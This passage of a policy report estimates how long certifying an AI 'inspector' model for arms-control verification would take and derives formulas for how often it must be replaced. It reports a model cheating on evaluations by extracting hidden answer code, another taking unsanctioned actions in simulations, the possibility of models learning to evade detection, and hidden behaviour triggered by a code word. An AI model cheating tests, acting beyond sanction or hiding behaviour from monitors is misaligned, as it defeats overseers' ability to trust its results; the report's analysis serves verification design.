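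The consent rule explains much less of the delay for complicated equipment. The IAEA did not need a vote on its new cameras, yet they took up to nine and a half years to reach nuclear sites. The Open Skies members took eight years to move to digital. The deadlock over Cyprus blocked their commission for 18 months of that time, and the American refusal in 2018 held up the Tu-214 for 13 days. The other delays came mostly from testing, money and engineering.

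Two further Open Skies cases support this. The treaty allowed infrared and radar sensors from the start, but Orych reports that no member had certified either by 2015. Simmons mentions that few manufacturers offered suitable infrared systems. The United States struggled to fit digital cameras to its aircraft. The work was supposed to take three years, but technical problems helped push the expected completion to February 2021, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet*. Those problems arose before any other country had to approve the result.

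The complexity of the equipment seems to set the minimum approval time, while a rule that requires everyone's consent adds a delay that is usually modest but occasionally enormous. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases timed from different starting points. For example, the OPCW's 12 years are counted from a formal proposal, while the IAEA's nine and a half are counted from the first design contract. An inspector model would be complicated equipment, so a lenient consent rule alone would not make its approval quick.

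Two rival governments may have no inspectorate to leave upgrades to. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms between two parties, the parties inspected each other. Even in agreements with more members, a body set up by the treaty did the inspecting in only 26% of cases. Two governments that wanted something like the OPCW's 30-day rule would therefore have to create an inspectorate or agree in advance to accept each other's replacements.

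The table shows the times for first approval and for later upgrades.

| Equipment | Who must agree to an upgrade | First approval | Later upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies cameras | The commission on the rules, then every country at the certification | 26 months of treaty negotiations, 1990–1992 | About 8 years from film to digital |
| Open Skies aircraft with an approved type of camera | Every country at the certification | No date | 22 days from the start of the 2018 certification to the last signature |
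| IAEA surveillance cameras | The IAEA | No date | Up to 9.5 years to first installation, then 4–5 years planned for full replacement |
| OPCW equipment of a new type | Member states | Less than a month after the convention took effect, following years of preparation | 10 years for digital instant cameras, 12 years for duct tape |
| OPCW equipment of an approved type | OPCW staff, after notifying members | Covered by approval of the type | 30 days |
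| OPCW designated laboratories | The OPCW, on test results | Three good results in a row | A new test at least once a year |

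## How long certifying an inspector model would take, stage by stage

To certify an inspector model, the parties would have to agree on requirements and pass marks, choose or train a candidate, establish where its weights came from, authenticate it, complete host certification, run joint trials, get political approval and install it. Nobody has done this, so the best evidence on timing comes from researchers' forecasts for verification technology and the time evaluators now spend on new AI models.

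The order of the work matters as much as the total time, because each month of work after the inspector model is frozen makes it a month older. Two governments could spend five years on requirements, buildings and secure hardware without adding to the model's age, as long as they froze it after that work was done.

The published forecasts mostly concern work that could come before certification. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and implementing an "evaluations bot" would take 1–4 years. They give the same range for trusted execution environments, and 2–5 years for secure processors that are attached to AI chips and can check what the chips compute. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence in most of the figures.

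*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. If the parties froze a model before any of this existed, it could be years old by the time testing began.

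### Requirements and pass marks

The parties first have to write down what the inspector will decide, which answers it may give, and how often it may miss a violation or make a false accusation. A single government can do something similar in about two months. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government testing before release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). On 4 August, Stanciuc reported that the White House had finalised it (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

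Rival governments would need longer, because the American framework avoids the questions they would find hardest. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration still hadn't published the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the benchmarks are classified and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Neither party to a treaty would let the other hold both roles, or accept a pass mark it could not see.

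The United States and the Soviet Union took two years after the INF Treaty to sign procedures for neutron detectors, so six months to two years seems a reasonable range for agreeing on an inspector model's requirements. The most likely cause of delay is a dispute over the two error rates, since the host worries more about false accusations and the monitor about missed violations. That dispute should be easier to settle in a treaty where each side is both host and monitor.

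The model doesn't age during this time, but the requirements can go out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test by Britain's AI Security Institute that simulated an attack on a small company network. The institute then built harder tests. Experts spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). The institute expected it to last "for a lot longer" than it did (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). On 1 December, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run (AI Security Institute, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

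Five months is 1.4 doublings at the recent pace. An inspector's acceptance test could become too easy in the same way. Suppose the parties agree in January 2027 that the inspector must catch violations written by that month's best models, then freeze a candidate in January 2028. Passing the test would show only that the candidate can catch violations written by the best models of a year earlier.

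Test cases can also leak into training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material during training, so the company built a second benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. To avoid both problems, treaty parties could agree before the freeze date on the error rates and a method for producing test cases, then write the cases after that date with the best models available.

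### Choosing or training the candidate

The parties could choose an existing model in days, but their choice determines the starting gap, the number of doublings the candidate is behind the frontier on its freeze date. If a model is already public, its freeze date is in effect the day the parties record its hash, so the starting gap includes how far it has fallen behind by then.

Open-weight models are the obvious candidates, because both sides can download and study them. In tests by the AI Security Institute in 2025, they were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, or 1.7 to 2.8 doublings at the recent pace. Even before certification began, a model 10 months behind would have been close to the estimated tolerable gap for checking code. The institute has since measured narrower gaps, but cautions that these do not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in cyber ability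 by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A leading company's closed model would start nearer the frontier, but the company would have to let a foreign government examine its weights. The governments could also train a new model together before the freeze date. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of chips for multiple months, so the training might take that long. The new model might still start far behind the frontier, because companies would be reluctant to share their best methods with a joint project.

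This stage could stall solely over which country's model to use. Each government has reason to refuse any model trained by the other's companies, and a third country may not have a good enough one.

### Establishing where the weights came from

A model's provenance is the history of how its developer produced it. To make that history checkable, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records a hash of each one together with the code and data used in between. Cankaya lists a similar rule among the things rival powers might agree on, with the hashes going to at least one independent body. An examiner can then repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and see whether the result matches the later one.

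Spot checks like this are good at exposing a largely false record but poor at finding a small change. Suppose the record has 10,000 stretches of training and the developer departed from the declared code or data in ten of them. Examiners would need to re-run about 2,600 stretches, or a quarter of the run, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the original training took 90 days, re-running that many would take a little over three weeks on an equally powerful cluster and almost eight months on one a tenth as powerful.

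Examiners can do most of this during training, which leaves little to do after the freeze date. But they need a computing cluster that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the infrastructure still to be built. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so an honest re-run might not match exactly unless engineers control for this.

The record has to begin when training does, because the other side would have little reason to believe one that the developer assembled afterwards. This requirement probably rules out most existing models, including the open-weight ones that would be quickest to choose.

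### Authentication: the hardest stage

In authentication, the monitor has to confirm that the inspector reports truthfully, even in the one case where the host most wants a false report. Outside evaluators usually have about a month to test a new model, though for a different purpose. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Under the American order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to certain models before their first release to selected partners. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by "several weeks" to strengthen and test its safeguards.

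Deeper studies take two to three months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. A newer model can appear before a review on this scale is finished. METR was still revising its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns an Anthropic report dated February, after 27 April. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not apply to Mythos Preview, which the AI Security Institute had already tested in April.

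Evaluators can assess a model more quickly when they already know its predecessor. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, with no changes to its architecture or training incentives that seemed critical to the risk. METR could therefore build on its earlier work.

These evaluators mainly test what a model can do, and they have the developer's help. For GPT-5, METR used OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" to be more confident that the test results were not misleading. A rival government's answers would give certifiers very little confidence.

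Even a model's ability can be hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

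Ruling out hidden behaviour is much harder, because testers can only try a sample of the possible inputs. If a model passes a million varied test cases, the monitor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million cases of that kind. That would be excellent for most purposes, but the host chooses what the inspector reads and needs only one input that works. If a single eight-letter code word triggered the hidden behaviour, testers would have about 209 billion possible words to try, which would take more than 500 years at a million a day. Testers can search more cleverly, but they have no general method that is sure to find such a behaviour.

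Good test results are also ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that current evaluations cannot assess what a model is inclined to do. They estimate that agreements on how models must behave, including ways to verify them, would take "1–100? years".

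Two competent teams can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, while the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it took unsanctioned actions more often than two of its predecessors. The teams tested the model in different situations, so both may be right. But if rival governments had two conflicting results like these, each would probably believe the one that suited it.

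An alternative is to look inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, in terms people can understand. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US national laboratory, judge that these methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. They contrast this with the neutron measurements under the INF Treaty, which trained experts could check independently against an objective standard.

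Nobody can currently tell with confidence whether a finished model's weights contain anything hidden, so authentication may have to depend more on provenance than on inspecting the weights. The monitor could get a definite answer to whether a particular computation, using code and data that both sides have examined, produced exactly those weights.

The most thorough method would be joint training. The two governments would agree on the code and data, each would run the whole training on its own hardware, and they would compare hashes at every checkpoint. Neither would have to rely on spot checks or on the other's chips. The computing bill would double, but the work would take little longer because the two runs would happen at the same time. Engineers would have to make the arithmetic match exactly on both sides' hardware, which could be difficult at this scale.

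Provenance can show that nobody altered the model outside the agreed process. But the training data would be far too large for people to read in full, so both sides could miss something harmful in it. A model trained on clean data can also have unintended weaknesses. The parties would therefore still need to test the model's accuracy and its resistance to deception.

If the training record is complete and the type of model is familiar, authentication might take about a month, which is what evaluators get now. If examiners still had questions about the record, four months seems more realistic. Without a record, there is no sound upper limit. Authentication could stall if the model wrongly answered "true" even once and nobody could explain why, because the error might be an ordinary mistake or a sign of sabotage, and examiners could not tell which from the weights.

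### Host certification and joint trials

Most of host certification concerns the enclosure, so the host can finish that part before the freeze date by using a stand-in model of similar size. The INF timetable for neutron detectors allowed five to 14 weeks for a comparable examination. An enclosure full of AI chips is much more complicated, but Cankaya's design does not need mutually trusted chips, so the host's engineers would not have to verify every processor. They would check the cabling, the devices that control what data can leave, and the physical isolation of the system. Guards or cameras would watch the system from then on.

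After the freeze date, the host would still need to test whether the candidate's answers could reveal secrets. This might take two weeks if the enclosure permits only a few fixed answers, and longer if it permits more. The longest delay would come from a demand to retrain the model for secrecy, as Duddu and He did with theirs, because the monitor would then have to authenticate the new weights.

In joint trials, both sides run complete inspections on sample material, some of which contains violations. Cankaya considers testing essential for learning what typical false alarms look like and what causes them. Without that knowledge, a host could dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, or a monitor could treat every malfunction as a violation and wreck the agreement.

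The slow part would be arguing over wrong verdicts, since each side would want to know why each one happened before going on. The computing should be quick by comparison. If the inspector makes no false accusation in 300 independent honest cases, the parties can be 95% confident that its false accusation rate is below 1%. Rowstron's audits took up to about 85 minutes each, so 300 would take at most about 18 days on one machine. To show a rate below 0.1%, the parties would need 3,000 such cases, which ten machines could run in the same time.

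Trials could also stall over who gets access first. In September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The institute did not lose access to new OpenAI models, as its December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show. Still, rivals could easily have the same dispute over the order of testing, since it arose even between close allies.

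### Political approval and installation

Politicians can also decide how much time the testers get. An early version of the American order gave the government 90 days to review a model. The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version allowed 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Governments certifying an inspector might also shorten the tests.

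Approval could take days if leaders settle the rules in advance and let technical officials apply them. If every model needs a new political decision, the time is hard to predict. In earlier inspection regimes, governments held up equipment for as little as 13 days (the Russian Tu-214 aircraft) and as long as 12 years (duct tape). With an inspector model, a more capable AI system might also appear while officials are deliberating and make them doubt whether the candidate is still good enough.

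Installing the enclosure requires construction work. Cankaya thinks this should take weeks or months and use existing components, because new AI hardware takes years to arrive. This is a design goal that nobody has tested in a working data centre. If the enclosures are ready before the freeze date, installing the model means copying the weights, checking the hash and inspecting the site, which should take days or at most a few weeks. A candidate model too large for the enclosure's hardware would require more construction.

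### Three estimates of the certification lag

The three estimates below are original to this report. They cover only the months after the freeze date and assume that each stage begins when the one before it ends.

| Work after the freeze date | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising requirements | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Provenance | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Authentication | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Host certification | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
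| Joint trials | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Political approval and installation | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Certification lag in months** | **3** | **12** | **36** |

In the **fast case**, certification takes 3 months. Before the parties freeze the model, they have agreed on the requirements, and the enclosures have been installed and approved. They trained the model jointly or re-ran the training as it progressed, so its provenance is settled on the freeze date. The model closely resembles an inspector they have already accepted, so the monitor can authenticate it in a month. Technical officials can give the final approval. These conditions are very unlikely for a first inspector model, but two governments with a working system might meet them for a successor.

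**Middle (12 months).** The requirements and enclosures are again ready in advance, and the developer has kept a full training record, but examiners do much of the re-running after the freeze date. Authentication takes four months because the model is new to both sides. The parties dispute some test results but resolve the disputes without changing the weights. Political leaders approve the model individually and do not use their approval as leverage. For a first inspector, several years of preparation would come before these 12 months.

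In the **slow case**, certification takes 36 months. The parties choose a model when they sign the agreement, much as the START negotiators listed equipment in the treaty's annexes, and only then prepare to test it. They spend a year on provenance, completing a trusted cluster and checking an incomplete training record. This assumes that work on the cluster is already well advanced, since published forecasts for similar technology run to four or five years. Authentication relies heavily on testing the finished model, and the parties have to revise requirements that have become outdated.

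All three estimates assume that the candidate passes without any change to its weights.

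## Calculating how often an inspector must be recertified

Whether the parties can accept a certification lag of 3, 12 or 36 months depends on how fast frontier models improve, how far behind them the candidate started, and how far behind an inspector can be and still do its job. A formula combines these three factors to give the longest safe interval between successive inspector models.

### The formula

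The formula uses five quantities:

- D is the doubling time, in months.
- L is the certification lag, in months.
- s is the starting gap, in doublings.
- G is the tolerable gap, in doublings.
- R is the recertification interval, in months.

On its freeze date, the candidate is s doublings behind the frontier. Every month after that adds 1/D doublings. When a successor takes over, L + R months have passed, so the gap just before replacement is:

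s + (L + R)/D

The gap is at its widest then, so an inspector that is still within the tolerable gap on its last day was within it all along. Requiring the gap to be no more than G and solving for R gives:

R ≤ (G − s)D − L

The product (G − s)D is the model's useful life, counted from its freeze date. Certification takes the first L months, leaving only the rest for inspections. If nothing is left, the model is out of date by its first day of use.

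For example, suppose the parties freeze a model on 1 January 2027, when it is one doubling behind the frontier. A model can be up to four doublings behind and still do the inspection task, and the frontier doubles every 3.6 months. The model's useful life is therefore three doublings, or 10.8 months, and ends around 25 November. If certification takes three months, inspections can start on 1 April and the model can serve for 7.8 months. If it takes 12 months, inspections start about five weeks after the model has gone out of date.

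Shortening certification by one month lengthens the recertification interval by one month. Tolerating one more doubling, or starting with a gap one doubling smaller, lengthens it by D months.

### Three lags at three rates of progress

At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier's time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in 3 months, 10-fold in 12 and 1,000-fold in 36. Over 36 months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to almost 14 years of full-time work. That is ten doublings, which is too far to extrapolate with any confidence. But after only four doublings, an inspector that started one doubling behind would be five behind, which exceeds a tolerable gap of four.

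The table gives the longest recertification interval when s = 1 and G = 4. A tolerable gap of four doublings lies between the earlier estimates for checking code (three) and for telling training from inference (six). The table uses the recent doubling time, the 2019–2025 average, and a much slower 12 months, which an international agreement or technical limits might cause.

| Doubling time | Useful life from freeze date | 3-month lag | 12-month lag | 36-month lag |
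|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 7.8 months | Fails | Fails |
| 7 months | 21 months | 18 months | 9 months | Fails |
| 12 months | 36 months | 33 months | 24 months | 0 |

A 36-month lag is too long at any of these rates. Even with a 12-month doubling time, the inspector reaches its limit on the day it enters service.

Faster progress shortens the recertification interval by a larger percentage than the doubling time, because the lag stays the same. With a three-month lag, reducing the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 shortens the interval from 18 months to 7.8. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the interval would be 2.4 months.

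### The effect of the tolerable gap

The tolerable gap, G, is the least certain quantity, and the recertification interval is very sensitive to it. With a 3.6-month doubling time and a three-month lag, lowering G from four to two cuts the interval from 7.8 months to about 18 days, while raising it to eight extends the interval to 22 months. With G at eight, even a 12-month lag leaves 13.2 months between recertifications. The earlier estimates of G could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so nobody can yet say whether a real inspector would need replacing every few weeks or every two years.

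The next table applies those estimates to the three tasks that have a limit, again with a starting gap of one doubling.

| Task and tolerable gap | D = 3.6, L = 3 | D = 3.6, L = 12 | D = 7, L = 3 | D = 7, L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling training from inference (6) | 15 months | 6 months | 32 months | 23 months |
| Checking code (3) | 4.2 months | Fails | 11 months | 2 months |
| Judging whether a new model is dangerous (1) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

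Judging new models fails in every case because the starting gap uses up the whole tolerance before testing begins. Even a candidate at the frontier, with a three-month lag, could do this work for only 18 days at the recent pace, or four months at the older pace. The same certified model would therefore have a different recertification deadline for each task.

### Why the starting gap is rarely zero

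A starting gap of zero would require a leading developer to share its newest model with a rival government, so the parties may have to settle for an older model or an open-weight one.

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail in months. If the candidate is m months behind and the frontier has been moving at a steady pace, then s = m/D, and the formula becomes:

R ≤ GD − m − L

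Each month that the candidate is already behind when it is frozen therefore has the same effect as a month of certification. Two governments gain nothing if they cut four months of testing by choosing a model that is four months older.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. Four months is 1.1 doublings at the recent pace, close to the value of one in the tables. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

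The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public data and eight to ten months behind on those with private data. This may be because developers tune their models to public tests, or because the test material gets into the training data. A host's secret code is more like a private test, so the larger figure may be safer to use for an inspector.

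With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tolerable gap of four doublings (14.4 months) and a three-month lag, a candidate four months behind the frontier must be recertified every 7.4 months, and one nine months behind every 2.4 months. The four and nine months are measured against closed models that the public can use. If the frontier also includes unreleased models a further three months ahead, the candidate nine months behind fails, because its gap and the lag add up to 15 months.

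The gap could be even wider than the international average for a government that accepted only its own country's open-weight models. Several of the strongest open-weight models on Epoch AI's list are Chinese, and the United States might refuse all of them. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before its closed GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3-mini, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

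The first table assumes that the candidate starts one doubling behind, which is 3.6 months at the fastest pace and 12 months at the slowest. If the candidate always starts four months behind instead, a 36-month lag with a 12-month doubling time allows eight months of use rather than none. At the recent pace, the change makes almost no difference.

### Overlapping certifications

Once the first inspector is in use, its successor has to be ready on time, so the parties must freeze the successor L months before the handover. If the lag is longer than the recertification interval, they have to start on the next candidate before they have finished the current one. On average, the number under test at once is L/R. (The same relation, known as Little's law, gives the average number of customers in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay.)

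One case in the first table has a seven-month doubling time, a 12-month lag and a nine-month interval. In that case, the parties freeze model A on 1 January 2027 and first use it on 1 January 2028. They have to freeze model B on 1 October 2027, three months before A's first inspection, so they choose B without knowing how A performs in real use. They cannot correct any weakness that A's inspections expose until model C, which they freeze in July 2028 and first use in July 2029.

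In this case L/R is 1.33, so two candidates are under test for three months out of every nine, and one for the other six. If each candidate needs 20 specialists from each government throughout its certification, each government needs 27 specialists on average and 40 during the overlaps. For checking code at the same pace, the interval is two months, so six candidates are under test at once and each government needs 120 specialists. If the interval is 18 days and the lag is three months, five candidates are under test at once, and the two governments have to approve 20 models a year.

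The figure of 20 specialists is an assumption, since nobody has staffed such a process. METR's work measuring models' time horizons gives some idea of the labour, though it is a much narrower job because METR uses tasks it already has and doesn't have to negotiate the result with a hostile government. According to METR, measuring one model takes about 1,000 runs. In theory these should finish in about a day, but the whole job usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR says it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

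More staff can shorten the interval between models, but each model would still be L months past its freeze date when it entered service. Even if the parties introduced a new inspector every day, the gap could never be smaller than s + L/D. With a 12-month lag, a 3.6-month doubling time and a starting gap of one doubling, that minimum is 4.3 doublings, so no schedule can meet a tolerable gap of four.

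The calculation so far also assumes that every candidate passes. If one fails at the end of its certification, the inspector in use has to serve for two intervals instead of one. To be able to absorb a single failure, the parties must halve the interval:

R ≤ ((G − s)D − L)/2

For a three-month lag at the recent pace, that means freezing a new candidate every 3.9 months instead of every 7.8, and doing twice as much testing.

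### How slow progress would have to be

Governments that can't shorten certification can ask what rate of progress would make their existing process adequate. Solving the same inequality for the doubling time gives:

D ≥ (L + R)/(G − s)

Suppose they want to recertify the inspector once a year, so R = 12, and the starting gap is one doubling. The table shows the shortest doubling time that would allow yearly recertification, with how much slower that is than the recent 3.6 months in brackets.

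| Certification lag | Tolerable gap of 4 | Tolerable gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months (1.4 times slower) | 7.5 months (2.1 times) |
| 12 months | 8 months (2.2 times) | 12 months (3.3 times) |
| 36 months | 16 months (4.4 times) | 24 months (6.7 times) |

With a 12-month lag and a tolerable gap of four, annual recertification would not quite have been feasible at the average pace of 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled every seven months. A 36-month lag would be workable only if progress were less than half as fast as that average.

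Governments could slow the frontier by limiting the computing power that developers use. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine a model of how computing power and better algorithms lengthen time horizons with the observation that horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in computing power. If so, lengthening the doubling time of horizons from 3.6 months to eight would require the computing power used in AI development to take 2.2 times as long to double. Under OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, Whitfill and colleagues expect models to reach one-month horizons at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend would predict.

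The supporting experiments are limited, as the researchers acknowledge. The theory also rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more computing power. METR has since estimated that AI causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI can keep finding better methods with existing computers, limits on computing power would slow frontier AI progress less than the theory predicts.

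The parties should calculate the recertification interval from the fastest progress a cheater could plausibly make, which might be much faster than the agreement allows. If everyone complied, an agreement that slows AI development would also make inspectors go out of date more slowly. But the inspector is there to catch a party that doesn't comply, and that party's secret systems would be improving faster than everyone else's.

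### How wrong the result could be

Ordinary statistical error in the doubling time is enough to change whether a 12-month lag works. With s = 1 and G = 4, the lag works only if the doubling time is longer than four months. METR (2026) estimates the doubling time at 3.5 to 5.3 months for models released since 2023. At the low end of that range, a 12-month lag is more than a month too long, but at the high end it leaves almost four months for inspections.

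A three-month lag is much safer, since the same range gives intervals of about 7.6 to 12.9 months. Corrections to the human task times matter even less. When ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts, measured horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time barely changed. Even a 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would alter the 7.8-month interval by only about a month.

Estimates of the doubling time can also change faster than the parties could certify an inspector. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. With a 12-month lag and the same s and G, that would have allowed 12 months between recertifications. By February 2026, the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, which would have allowed about nine weeks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and the institute couldn't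 tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

Experts have not anticipated such changes well. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's estimate was roughly 2 times.

When the pace changes during a model's life, the parties can add up the gap period by period. For the model with a useful life of 10.8 months, suppose the doubling time falls from 3.6 to 1.8 months half a year after the freeze date. The first six months use 1.7 of the three available doublings, and the remaining 1.3 last 2.4 months. The useful life therefore shrinks to 8.4 months. After a three-month lag, that leaves 5.4 months for inspections instead of 7.8.

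A sudden advance gives the parties no time to adjust. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its index of cyber capabilities, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A seven-month jump in the skills an inspector needs would shorten its useful life by seven months, cutting the 7.8-month interval to 0.8 months, or about 24 days. Any inspector that had been in service longer than that would immediately be out of date. The parties could plan for this by subtracting a reserve from R, but a seven-month reserve would use up almost the whole interval.

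The yearly average can look reasonable even when such a jump has ruined the schedule. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, close to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November on their new tasks. But about half of the year's growth seems to have come in the short interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

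The formula also treats every doubling of the time horizon as equally important, which is not quite right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to see how task length relates to difficulty for AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters little for a candidate whose horizon is already several hours. But a host might prefer a small model with a horizon of a few minutes, because it is easier to run in a sealed enclosure. For such a model, the number of doublings would overstate how far behind it is.

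## Ways to shorten recertification, and what each gives up

Two governments that have certified one inspector model do not have to repeat all the work for its successor. Under the 12-month estimate, they would spend two months on provenance, four on authentication, two on host certification, two on joint trials, and two on approval and installation together. Six methods might shorten some of these stages, but each reduces assurance or limits the choice of the next model.

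### Certify the enclosure once and replace only the model

The enclosure does not need to become more capable every few months, so the parties could approve it once and keep it for years. The cabling, output filter, hash check and memory-clearing procedure would stay the same. A new model would only have to run on the approved hardware and choose from the same few permitted answers. The host would still test whether those answers could reveal secrets, but host certification might take two weeks instead of two months.

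Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. CIVET, an American information barrier that Cankaya cites, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and released only a go/no-go result. Cankaya wants AI inspections to let the parties change the screening software without installing new hardware, as CIVET did.

The part of the enclosure that needs the closest checking can be small. Cankaya separates a simple "instructor", which compares results and controls what leaves, from a fast "executor", which does the heavy computing and which nobody has to trust. When the system re-runs a computation the host has declared, it gives the executor the inputs but not the declared output, so a rigged executor cannot copy the expected answer. This safeguard does not protect an inspector's verdict, because there is no earlier answer to compare it with. In one research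 prototype, the device that guards an untrusted processor's output took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

Engineers can formally verify code of that size, which means proving mathematically that it meets a written specification for every permitted input. This used to be too expensive for most software because, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), it took years of expert effort. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs that Anthropic's model Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries.

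Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. For rival governments, this independent check is as valuable as the speed, because each could run Rocq on its own computers.

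The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, whereas a large AI model runs on many processors at once. They also don't rule out other kinds of bug, and Claude could not prove some of its targets. The parties could realistically expect proofs for the enclosure's output filter and file-handling code, but not yet for everything that runs the model.

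A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They work at a company that sells verification services, but there is independent evidence for their point. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for generating verified code, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER's creators had accepted all 80. Treaty parties would therefore need to spend their time on the specification, which is at least much shorter than the code.

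None of this extends to the model's judgement. A proof can cover only an exact statement, such as "the filter releases only these four words". Nobody can prove that "the model answers 'false' whenever the code breaks the treaty", because nobody has an exact definition of breaking the treaty. If they had one, an ordinary program might be able to do the inspection.

The main objection to a permanent enclosure is that it limits the choice of successor. A better model may need more memory or a different kind of chip, and the parties would have to choose between an inferior inspector and new construction. They could reduce this risk by installing more computing power than the first model needs. Any flaw in the enclosure will also affect every model that runs in it. In an enclosure like Duddu and He's, for example, all parties have to trust the chip manufacturer, so discovering a weakness in the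 chip would reopen both host certification and authentication.

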